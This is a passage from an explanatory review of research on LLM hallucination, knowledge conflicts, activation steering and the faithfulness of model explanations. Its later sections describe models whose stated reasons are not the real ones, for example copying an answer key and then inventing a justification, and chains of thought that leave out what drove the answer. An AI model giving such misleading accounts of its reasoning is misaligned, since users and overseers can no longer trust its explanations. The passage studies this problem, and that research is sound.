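|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mull | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.168 |
| Oban | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.795 |
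| Skye | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.037 |

The full model would have answered "Mull". Without its copying heads, the model gives "Oban" a much lower probability, which suggests that "Oban" came from the document. Contrasting the two sets of probabilities moves "Oban" into first place.

The division can also give nonsense a high score. If the full model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01 and the masked model gave it 0.00001, "Paris" would score 10 and easily outscore the other tokens. Huang (2026) warns about this problem in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. The usual safeguard is to consider only tokens that are already plausible under the full model.

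Gema and colleagues tested DeCoRe mainly on two sizes of Llama 3. The table gives results for the version that sets $\alpha$ by entropy.

| Test | 8B | 8B with DeCoRe | 70B | 70B with DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting memorised text (MemoTrap) | 65.9 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 74.1 |
| Following an altered document (NQ-Swap) | 60.6 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| Consistency of XSum summaries (factKB) | 47.6 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
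| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 56.6 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.6 | 53.0 | 66.5 | 49.1 |

DeCoRe helps most when the answer is in the prompt, as its design suggests. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that it does almost nothing for facts the model must recall from training. The large gain on XSum was in the score from factKB, an automatic consistency checker, while the ROUGE score fell slightly.

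The last row, for the 70B model, is more troubling. DeCoRe raised the share of true answers by half a point, but many more answers were uninformative. The test can count "I have no comment" as a true answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell by 17 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the larger model's informativeness results as competitive.

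DeCoRe must also compute two predictions for every token. A rival method, context-aware decoding, compares the model's predictions with and without the document. It did better than DeCoRe on NQ-Swap at both sizes, but it works only if there is a separate document to remove.

### Spectral editing of activations

DeCoRe changes the model's predictions after the network has produced them. In *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues instead changed the activations inside the network, aiming to keep the parts that vary with truthful answers and remove those that vary with untruthful ones.

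The preparation needs a set of questions, each with a truthful and an untruthful answer. For question $i$, the method records three activation vectors at a given layer: $h_i$ for the question alone, $h_i^+$ with the truthful answer and $h_i^-$ with the untruthful one. It then computes two tables of covariance, which show how strongly each number in one vector rises and falls with each number in another:

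$$\Omega^+=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i(h_i^+)^\top,\qquad \Omega^-=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i(h_i^-)^\top$$

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives a list of directions for each table, ordered by strength of covariance. The method puts the strongest directions from the truthful table in a matrix $U^+$ and the weakest from the untruthful table in a matrix $U^-$.

When the model is in use, the method projects each activation $z$ onto both sets of directions. Each projection keeps only the part of $z$ that lies along the directions in that set.

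$$z^+=U^+U^{+\top}z,\qquad z^-=U^-U^{-\top}z$$

The method adds the two results and rescales each coordinate so that its overall size across the text stays the same. The network then continues computing from the edited activation, with its weights unchanged.

Qiu and colleagues computed the projections from 2,000 examples in one dataset, HaluEval, and tested them on another, TruthfulQA, so the method could not simply fit the test data. On multiple-choice questions, the 7B Llama 2 Chat model gave its highest probability to the best answer 36.96% of the time before editing and 39.41% after, a gain of about 20 of the 817 questions. The paper's introduction reports this result alongside a slowdown of only 3.67%, but that slowdown comes from a lighter setting that edits four layers and scores 38.31%. The setting that scores 39.41% edits 21 layers and takes about 21% longer per question.

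The benefit was smaller when the model wrote its own answers. The share of true answers rose from 47.4% to 50.7%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. The benefit was also smaller in larger models, with multiple-choice gains of 0.3 points for the 13B model and 0.1 for the 70B.

As a check, the researchers swapped the roles of the truthful and untruthful examples, and the score fell to 35.1%, below that of the unedited model. They take this as proof that the directions capture truthfulness. But the score fell almost as far, to 35.9%, when they kept the right directions and simply averaged the two projections, so the check is weaker evidence than they claim.

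Interest in editing activations has grown since then. Of the 48 works on internal states in Huang's review, 29 date from 2026, although Huang deliberately emphasises the subject. Huang also cautions that these directions depend on the examples used to find them, so each new topic or model needs its own test.

### Noticing when an answer is probably wrong

A system can also estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and withhold the doubtful ones. Edinburgh researchers worked on this with several companies from February 2024 to February 2025, in a customer-service chatbot project supported by a grant from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. A small company led the project and supplied the chatbot platform, while a large one supplied banking data and access to customers for a pilot.

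*Addressing Hallucinations in Generative AI for Customer Service Applications* (Perez-Beltrachini, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks the minimum age for opening a bank account. A hallucinating chatbot answers "There is no limit!" A safer one says it isn't sure and passes the customer to a member of staff.

The project compared several ways to tell when the chatbot should do that. The cheapest is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words of its answer:

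$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\text{prompt})\right)$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ of an answer $n$ tokens long. Another way is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. A third is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. If ten samples gave "18" six times, "no minimum" twice, and "16" and "24" once each, the entropy would be 1.09. If all ten agreed, it would be zero.

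Repeated sampling is slow and takes a lot of compute for a busy chatbot, and agreement among the samples is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. Huang points out that a model can repeat a widespread misconception consistently, so ten samples from one model do not count as ten independent sources.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, took a different approach for systems that search for relevant passages before answering. They estimated how useful each passage would be to the particular model. For training questions with known answers, they gave the model one passage at a time and scored the result:

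$$v=\frac{a+e}{2}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, and $e$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the passage supports the answer. They then trained a small network to predict a passage's usefulness from the question and the passage alone. In use, it rates five passages and takes the highest rating as its confidence in the answer.

This formula gives a score of 0.5 both to a correct answer from memory with an irrelevant passage and to a wrong answer that a misleading passage fully supports. A second training objective, predicting correctness alone, should help the network distinguish the two.

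In one of the project's examples, a model had to name the company that a civil rights group, the NAACP, had "targeted" over unfair practices. It answered "Target Corporation" instead of Lockheed, probably because one passage was about Target. The network gave all three passages shown in the example very low ratings, so a chatbot using it would have declined to answer.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata report that their method matched or beat the sampling methods on six question sets, with much less computation. But they trained a separate predictor for each model and each question set. The project slides list new tasks, new models and longer answers as future work. The results in the slides come from public question sets, not from bank customers.

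Scoring is also harder when a system can decline to answer. Huang separates the share of questions a system answers, $C$, from its error rate on those answers, $R_{\text{sel}}$. The share of all questions that receive a wrong answer is $C\times R_{\text{sel}}$. A chatbot that answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong could halve its wrong answers by refusing 50 questions at random, but one in five of the answers it gave would still be wrong.

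### Current models

The models in these experiments are now old and small. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that by December 2024 many leading models hallucinated in fewer than 5% of cases on a summarisation test that the company Vectara maintains, though two very small models had rates of 25% and 28%. Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests showed that newer models still have trouble with harder material.

Neither result shows how often a current model invents an answer when it has no document to work from. That rate would depend heavily on how obscure the questions were and whether the model was allowed to decline to answer.

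The Edinburgh methods may not help the largest models much. Spectral editing had almost no effect at 70B parameters, and DeCoRe's gains on XSum and NQ-Swap shrank as the model grew. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't normally give customers. Those customers can still sample several answers and compare them.

Many products now search the web before answering. Huang cites an experiment in which search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on questions that included changing facts and false premises. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer models also lack facts that appeared after their training. Search gives the model a source, which may contradict what the model learned in training.

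## Knowledge conflicts: when the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A language model that searches the web before answering can get a fact from its parametric knowledge, which it stored in its weights during training, or from its contextual knowledge, which is the information in its prompt, including any document the search found. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two give different answers to the same question.

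Some researchers use the term more broadly. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), Rongwu Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Context against memory: the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.
- Context against context: two parts of the prompt contradict each other, such as an old news story and a newer one.
- Memory against memory: the model gives different answers to the same question when someone rephrases it, mainly because its training text contained conflicting claims.

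When documents contradict each other, their order can affect the model's answer, though studies disagree about how. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that models tended to favour whichever evidence came first. According to *MillStone* (2025), larger models favoured evidence that came later in an earlier benchmark called ConflictBank. Researchers have studied conflicts within a model's memory much less, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists only two notable earlier studies of them. Edinburgh's main work in this area is on conflicts between context and memory.

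### Why neither source is always right

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who heads the School of Informatics. The model finished training before Helen Hastie took the job, so it has stored an earlier head's name, but its search finds the School's current staff page. The chatbot should answer from the page. Newer information is a common cause of such conflicts, according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025).

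Now suppose a newer model has stored Hastie's name, but the search finds a page where a prankster has replaced it with another. The chatbot should ignore the page. In both cases the model has stored one name and read another, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which name is right.

Models often follow a prompt that contradicts their memory, but how often depends on how the falsehood is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which models went along with fluent false passages 96% of the time. If a program instead swaps one name for another, the passage may stop making sense, which gives the model a clue that something is wrong. A prompt can interfere with recall even when it doesn't contradict what the model learned. In another experiment the paper cites, after reading an irrelevant passage, models failed in more than 60% of cases to give an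 answer they had learned.

Following the prompt gives the right answer in the staff page example but not in the prankster one. How well it works also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following the prompt could be particularly harmful when one model is evaluating another's output.

### Finding a conflict inside the model

A team led from Edinburgh by Yu Zhao and Pasquale Minervini wanted to detect a conflict before the model answers, and then choose whether it uses the prompt or its memory. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of a conflict in the model's activations.

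Their main model, Llama3-8B, has 32 layers. Each layer adds its results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The model uses the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict the first token of its answer.

For each question, the team paired the model's remembered answer with two documents. One supported that answer and the other contradicted it. They ran the model on each version, recorded its activations at the last token, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two versions apart:

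$$P(\text{conflict}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top h}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, and $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $h$. This is called a linear probe. It can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so if it works on new questions, the activation must contain the relevant information in a fairly simple form. The team trained a separate probe for each layer.

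In the early layers, the probes did no better than guessing. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, then fell slightly. A second set of probes used only the conflict cases and predicted which source the answer would follow. These performed best at layer 16.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. But a gap of two layers is small, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

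From about layer 20 to layer 30, the activations were also more concentrated in a few large values when the model followed the document than when it answered from memory. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) compares documents that contradict the model's memory with documents that agree with it, and reports more concentrated activations when they contradict it.

The 90% figure comes from NQ-Swap, whose documents contain swapped-in names, so the probe could also have scored well by detecting text that reads oddly, without comparing it with the model's memory. A useful control would be swapped documents about facts the model had never learned, since these would read just as oddly but contradict nothing in its memory. Other conflict datasets share this problem because most are synthetic, as *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) points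 out.

### How SpARE works

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) went on to control which source a model relies on, using a method called SpARE. Earlier methods, including Edinburgh's own spectral editing, change the activation directly. An edit meant for one concept can then disturb others, because one number in an activation may play a part in many unrelated concepts. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason for this sharing, which is that networks represent more concepts than they have numbers by letting the concepts overlap.

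SpARE tries to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For Llama3-8B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$z=f(h)=\sigma\big(W(h-b)+b'\big),\qquad g(z)=b+\sum_i z_i d_i\approx h$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $W$, $b$ and $b'$ come from training. Each $z_i$ is the strength of one feature, and $d_i$ is the vector that the feature adds to the activation. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing.

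SpARE has four steps:

1. **Collect activations.** Give the model questions with conflicting documents and sort the cases by whether its answer followed the document or its memory. The prompts also contain three solved examples to show the answer format. The documents in these examples agree with the model's memory, so they give no hint about what to do in a conflict.

2. **Encode them.** Use the autoencoder to turn the last-token activations into features, and average each feature's strength over each group.

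3. **Select features.** Calculate the mutual information between each feature's strength, $Z_i$, and the source the answer followed, $Y$:

$$I(Z_i;Y)=\sum_{z_i,y}P(z_i,y)\log\frac{P(z_i,y)}{P(z_i)P(y)}$$

A feature's score is zero if it gives no information about whether the model followed the document or its memory. SpARE selects features from the highest score down until they account for a set share of the total, which was 7% for Llama3-8B. The vector $z_C$ contains the selected features that were stronger when the model followed the document, each set to its average strength in those cases. The vector $z_M$ does the same for the features that were stronger when the model followed its memory. All other entries in both vectors are zero.

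4. **Edit the activation.** To steer the model towards its memory, calculate what to remove, $z^-$, and what to add, $z^+$:

$$z^-=\min(z,z_C),\qquad z^+=\max(z_M-z,0)$$

$$h'=h+\alpha\big(-g(z^-)+g(z^+)\big)$$

The minimum prevents $z^-$ from exceeding the amount of a feature present. The maximum limits $z^+$ to what the feature needs to reach its usual level. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Swapping $z_C$ and $z_M$ steers the model towards the document instead.

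Suppose there are only two features, one associated with following the document and the other with answering from memory. For a certain question, $z=(2,\,0.5)$, while $z_C=(3,\,0)$ and $z_M=(0,\,1.5)$. Then:

$$z^-=\big(\min(2,3),\min(0.5,0)\big)=(2,\,0)$$

$$z^+=\big(\max(0-2,0),\max(1.5-0.5,0)\big)=(0,\,1)$$

The constant $b$ cancels, leaving $h'=h+\alpha(-2d_1+d_2)$. If $\alpha=1$, the edit removes all of the document feature and raises the memory feature from 0.5 to 1.5, its usual level. But the team used $\alpha=2$ for Llama3-8B, which in this example would subtract the document feature twice and raise the memory feature to 2.5. The limits in the formulas therefore don't stop the final edit from overshooting.

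SpARE keeps the original activation and adds only the change that results from editing $z$. Zhao and colleagues also tried rebuilding the whole activation from the edited $z$, but accuracy was nearly zero. The autoencoder loses information when it rebuilds an activation, evidently including something the model needs to answer the question.

### What SpARE achieved

The team tested SpARE on NQ-Swap and on Macnoise, another set of questions with false documents. They edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, only at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the one they were steering it towards.

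| Method | NQ-Swap, from memory | NQ-Swap, from document | Macnoise, from memory | Macnoise, from document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6% | 42.7% | 19.0% | 69.4% |
| Spectral editing (better version) | 21.0% | 57.1% | 14.2% | 72.0% |
| Task vectors | 24.2% | 41.9% | 21.2% | 88.5% |
| Activation addition | 37.9% | 51.9% | 26.2% | 73.0% |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7% | 65.7% | 28.6% | 78.7% |
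| Examples in the prompt | 43.7% | 73.4% | 29.5% | 51.8% |
| SpARE | 47.5% | 77.7% | 30.7% | 92.2% |

Task vectors replace the activation with its average over cases where the model used the desired source. Activation addition adds that average to the activation and subtracts the average for the other source.

SpARE is most usefully compared with putting examples in the prompt, which needs no access to the model's activations. To steer the model towards its memory, the team showed it examples in which the answer ignored a false document. On NQ-Swap, SpARE beat prompting with examples by about four points in each direction. On Macnoise, it led by only 1.2 points for answers from memory, which is less than the variation between sets of examples. It led by 40 points for answers from the document, partly because the examples did worse there than no steering.

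Even with SpARE, fewer than half of the answers matched the model's memory. Every method was worse at steering towards memory than towards the document. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise found that making a model copy from the prompt was easier than making it recall a fact.

The team also tested simplified versions of SpARE. Adding the desired features without removing the others gave worse results than no steering. Using fixed edits, without adjusting them to the features already present, gave about the same results as no steering. Removing features without adding any gave zero accuracy for both sources.

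Zhao and colleagues take that zero as a sign that SpARE removes the features behind the original behaviour. But if the edit had removed only a preference for the document, the model should still have sometimes given its remembered answer. It gave neither answer, so the edit probably damaged its ability to answer at all. Adding features may then work partly by repairing that damage.

Other results fit the team's account better. SpARE worked best in the middle layers, where the probes had detected conflicts most accurately. When the researchers steered the model towards its memory at layer 15, the probes immediately became worse at recognising the conflict, while steering towards the document made them better. The steering results connect the conflict signal with the choice of source more directly than the probe results alone.

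### Fewer features, or none

SpARE changes dozens of features in each layer, and later work suggests that most of them are unnecessary. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) strengthened SpARE's features one at a time. In two layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, some single features steered the model towards the document better than SpARE's whole set. SpARE selects features by their mutual information with the model's choice of source, but a feature can vary with that choice without causing it.

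Their own method looks for causal links between features by strengthening one feature, recording which others become more active in the same layer and later ones, and drawing an arrow to each. It keeps the features with many incoming arrows, because several influences are likely to meet there. For Gemma, this left eight features in total.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on questions where the models had originally ignored the document. Averaged over both datasets, the models followed the document 56.7% of the time with SpARE and 66.8% with the new method. More than half of that gain came from Gemma on Macnoise, where SpARE scored 43.0% and the new method 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score there to a poor choice of layers. *REAL* (2025) had also found that the choice of layers could be improved. It kept SpARE's way of extracting features for Llama3-8B but found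 layers 5, 11 and 12 useful as well as 13 to 16.

Sparse autoencoders may not be needed at all. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, steered models with one vector, the difference between two average activations:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{question alone}}-\bar h_{\text{question with false document}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ steers the model towards its memory and a negative one towards the document. The researchers chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction.

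This simple method beat SpARE in 12 of 16 comparisons, across four models, two datasets and both directions of steering. Most margins were small, between one and five points. Other methods sometimes did better than both. With Llama 3.1 on NQ-Swap, it made 55.5% of answers follow the document, while two rival methods reached 56.8% and 57.2%.

The result is a little surprising because activation addition also subtracts one average from another, and it did clearly worse than SpARE in the Edinburgh tests. But in those tests, activation addition took both averages from prompts with conflicting documents, grouped by which source the model followed. Lou and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without a document. How well a simple vector works evidently depends on the examples used to compute it.

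The comparison also leaves unclear what the vector represents, because a prompt with a false document differs from a bare question partly in containing a document at all. Lou and colleagues checked this by making vectors from irrelevant documents. On one dataset, the unsteered model answered from memory 15.9% of the time. The vector from conflicting documents raised this to 86.5%, and the vector from irrelevant ones raised it to 74.0%. They fairly conclude that the first vector captures more than general sensitivity to context, but on that dataset general sensitivity could account for most of the effect.

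They then applied the vector to other tasks. With Llama 3.1, the largest gain was from 62% to 82% on RGB, a test that rewards the model for using deliberately false documents. On CRAG, where the retrieved passages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

Other researchers have doubted the value of sparse autoencoders for steering in general. AxBench, a 2025 paper by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Training the autoencoders also takes a lot of computation. SpARE needs no training of its own, but the Edinburgh team had to train autoencoders for Llama 2 7B, which took about 300 hours per layer on a high-end graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory set of autoencoders for models with 70 billion or more weights.

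### Using steering in practice

All of SpARE's tests used models with seven to nine billion weights and questions with short answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SpARE may not work for long answers or for questions that need several steps of reasoning. Lou and colleagues report that their simpler vector also works on some larger models, but their main results come from models similar in size to those in the Edinburgh tests. Like DeCoRe and spectral editing, both methods need access to the model's internals.

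A practical system would also need a way to determine when to steer. On NQ-Swap questions without a conflict, Zhang and colleagues found that SpARE reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 88.2% for Llama3-8B and from 100% to 76.8% for Gemma. Their own method reduced it less, to 95.0% for Llama3-8B and 99.2% for Gemma.

The probe could in principle be used to limit steering to real conflicts, but 90% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions involve a conflict, and the probe is right 90% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. It would correctly flag 45 conflicts and wrongly flag 95 other questions, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

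Even a perfect detector wouldn't show which source to trust. In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume the retrieved document should be followed. That assumption gives the right answer about the Head of School if the document is the staff page, but the wrong one if it is the prankster's page. To tell the two pages apart, a system would need other evidence, such as when the page was last updated, who controls the website, or what other sources report. Zhao and colleagues suggest using another model as a critic, but the critic would need such evidence too.

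## Faithful explanations: whether a stated reason is the real one

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask for the reason behind it. Suppose a chatbot names a former Head of School from memory but, when asked why it gave that name, replies that it found it on the School's staff page. The explanation is plausible but false, and the user can't tell it is false from the reply alone.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person reading it. A reader can check whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the source document, but checking an explanation requires comparing it with the model's own computation, which is much harder to read.

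An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a multiple-choice quiz asks which planet has the shortest day, and someone has left the answer key in the prompt. The model copies the correct answer, B (Jupiter), from the key, then writes that Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, faster than any other planet. That is true, but it isn't why the model chose B. A faithful explanation would have been that it copied the key. A tester could expose the copying by changing the key to C (Mars). If the model then picks Mars and makes up a reason for it, the model was relying on the key.

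A faithful explanation can contain mistakes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts written reasoning as faithful if it reflects how the model got its answer, even if it includes a wrong calculation.

Some explanations highlight the parts of the input that mattered, such as the words "shortest day" in the quiz question. Others give a reason in a sentence or two. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Because a language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, this reasoning can influence the answer, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

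### Finding which words a model used

Researchers can test a highlight by erasure, which means deleting words and seeing whether the prediction changes. The best highlight is then the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible sets, so nobody can try them all for a long text.

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call hindsight bias. All four were at the University of Amsterdam, and three, including Ivan Titov, were also at Edinburgh. They trained a small network to decide whether one given digit, such as 8, appeared more often in a list than another, such as 1. It was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have been counting both digits. But erasure keeps only a single 8, because a list containing just an 8 still has more 8s than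 1s. The remaining 8 preserves the network's answer but doesn't show how the network reached it.

Their alternative, differentiable masking or DiffMask, trains small networks to predict which tokens the model can do without. It leaves the model's own weights alone and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the input and record its activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, have a small network read the activations so far and vote to keep or drop each token. A single vote to drop is enough, so the decision at layer $\ell$ is the product of the votes up to that point:

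$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)}$$

3. Replace the vector of each dropped token with a filler vector $b$. The method learns the filler, because a vector of zeros might mean something to the model:

$$\hat x_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

4. Run the model on the masked input and compare the new prediction, $\hat y$, with the original, $y$.
5. Adjust the small networks and the filler to keep as few tokens as possible without moving the prediction by more than a margin $m$:

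$$\min_{\phi,b}\sum_{x}\mathcal L_0(\phi,b\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(y\,\|\,\hat y)\le m$$

Here $\phi$ holds the weights of the small networks, $\mathcal L_0$ counts the tokens kept, and $D$ measures the difference between the predictions. In practice, training replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_{\phi,b}\sum_{x}\mathcal L_0(\phi,b\mid x)+\lambda\,\big(D(y\,\|\,\hat y)-m\big)$$

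The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the prediction moves further than the allowed limit and falls when it stays within that limit. This stops the small networks from dropping everything.

Training makes only slight changes at each step, but a token can only be kept or dropped. DiffMask therefore uses random values between 0 and 1 during training, with a nonzero probability of exactly 0. A token's final score is the probability that its value isn't 0.

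DiffMask protects against hindsight bias by using the same small networks on every example. An erasure search can fit a mask to one example by looking for deletions that leave the answer unchanged. A DiffMask network has to predict the mask from the activations at its layer, using weights that must also work on the other examples. In the digit task, an early activation shows whether a digit is one of the two to be counted, but not which of the two occurs more often. The small network therefore lacks the information to identify a single 8 as enough, and has to keep all the 8s and 1s. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted a separate mask to each example, the highlights again looked like those from erasure.

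The protection is probably weaker in the upper layers, where the activations may already contain the answer.

### What DiffMask found

The digit task has a known right answer, which is to give equal weight to every digit the network counts. De Cao and colleagues built the network so that it couldn't count in its first layer, which let them work out what each part did. They measured how far each method's highlights were from the right answer, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and about 0.69 means no overlap. DiffMask scored 0.00, exact erasure scored 0.27, and three other methods scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

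Real language tasks have no such right answer, and people can't supply one by marking the important words, because they can judge only whether a highlight is plausible. De Cao and colleagues instead checked whether the model behaved the same when DiffMask removed words and whether the highlights were stable.

The team first tested DiffMask on BERT, an early language model, as it judged the sentiment of film reviews. Removing 46% of the tokens left BERT's F1 score almost unchanged, at 38.3% compared with 37.9%. The highlights varied little when the team trained DiffMask five times from different starting points. DiffMask dropped pronouns and punctuation but kept adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive and negative words through the most layers, so BERT seems to use much the same cues as people.

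The other main test was question answering. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, while their opponents used a facility at San Jose State. Erasure kept little except "Stanford University" and discarded the question, but the model can't have found the answer without the question. DiffMask kept the question, the references to practising in both sentences, and all the places that could have been the answer. It dropped the Santa Clara Marriott only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers, which suggests that the hotel was still a possible answer until then.

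In the upper layers, DiffMask could usually remove more than 95% of the tokens while preserving over 90% of the predictions. When the model gave a wrong answer, DiffMask still kept the words of the right answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the right answer was still a candidate at that point.

These results are good evidence about which words BERT needed and at which layer it could do without them. They are weaker evidence about how it used those words. For example, a highlight on "practised" and two place names doesn't show how the model connected them.

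### Explanations that contradict each other

Explanations in words can describe how the facts connect, but a tester can't check them by deleting the words they leave out. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) instead checked whether a model would contradict itself. Pasquale Minervini co-wrote the paper while at University College London, so this was not Edinburgh work.

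They tested an entailment classifier, like those that check summaries against their sources, except that this one also explained its decisions. It had learned from about 570,000 pairs of sentences with explanations written by crowd workers. The search for contradictions had four steps:

1. Train a second network to work backwards from a first sentence and an explanation to a second sentence that could have led to that explanation.
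2. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it, by removing a "not" or changing a stock phrase. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the second network to get a new second sentence.
4. Run the original model on the new pair and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements exactly.

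In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in mid-air. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model said the first implied it, because "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", the model said the two sentences contradicted each other, because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged that 82% used realistic sentences, which implies about 443 realistic contradictions, a success rate of 4.5%. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed any contradiction worded differently from the prepared statements. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed.

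Explanations can contradict each other and still be faithful. Suppose a model says a photograph contains a dog when asked about animals, but no dog when asked about huskies. It may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in its vision. Camburu and colleagues didn't try to distinguish unfaithful explanations from errors of this kind. In their tests, a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone, so the explanation did determine the decision. Many of the contradictions therefore probably came from faulty decisions.

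A model can also be unfaithful without contradicting itself. The quiz model could explain its answers with sound astronomy every time while always copying them from the answer key.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test. A model has to edit an input so that its own prediction will change, for example by replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a film review, and the testers then run the model on the edited version. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the prediction. Passing this test shows that a model can predict what would change its answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

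### The argument against chains of thought

Many leading models now write a chain of thought before they answer. The argument that this text isn't a full record of their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If the text produced the answer, changing the text would change the answer.
2. Often, changing the text leaves the answer the same.
3. So in those cases, something other than the text produced at least part of the answer.
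4. A full record would include everything important that produced the answer, so the text is not a full record.

There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) paraphrased models' chains of thought or added mistakes to them. The models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the reasoning of 16 newer models. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. By contrast, for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, though only 24% were on medical questions.

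The first premise is weaker. If a tester deletes "7 × 8 = 56" from a chain, the model may work it out again. This is the same problem as hindsight bias in erasure, because a model may have used a step even if it can manage without it. The 18% figure therefore doesn't mean the other steps did nothing. Stronger evidence would show that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

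Even when changing the text changes the answer, the text may not be faithful. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a chain could influence a model's prediction without faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning. In the quiz example, writing about Jupiter's rotation might make the model more certain of B, even though it first got B from the answer key.

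*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of the routes information takes to the answer. In faithful reasoning, information goes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In the quiz, it also goes directly from the prompt to the answer. Researchers can estimate how much each route matters by blocking the model's access to the prompt or to the chain of thought when it answers.

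### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

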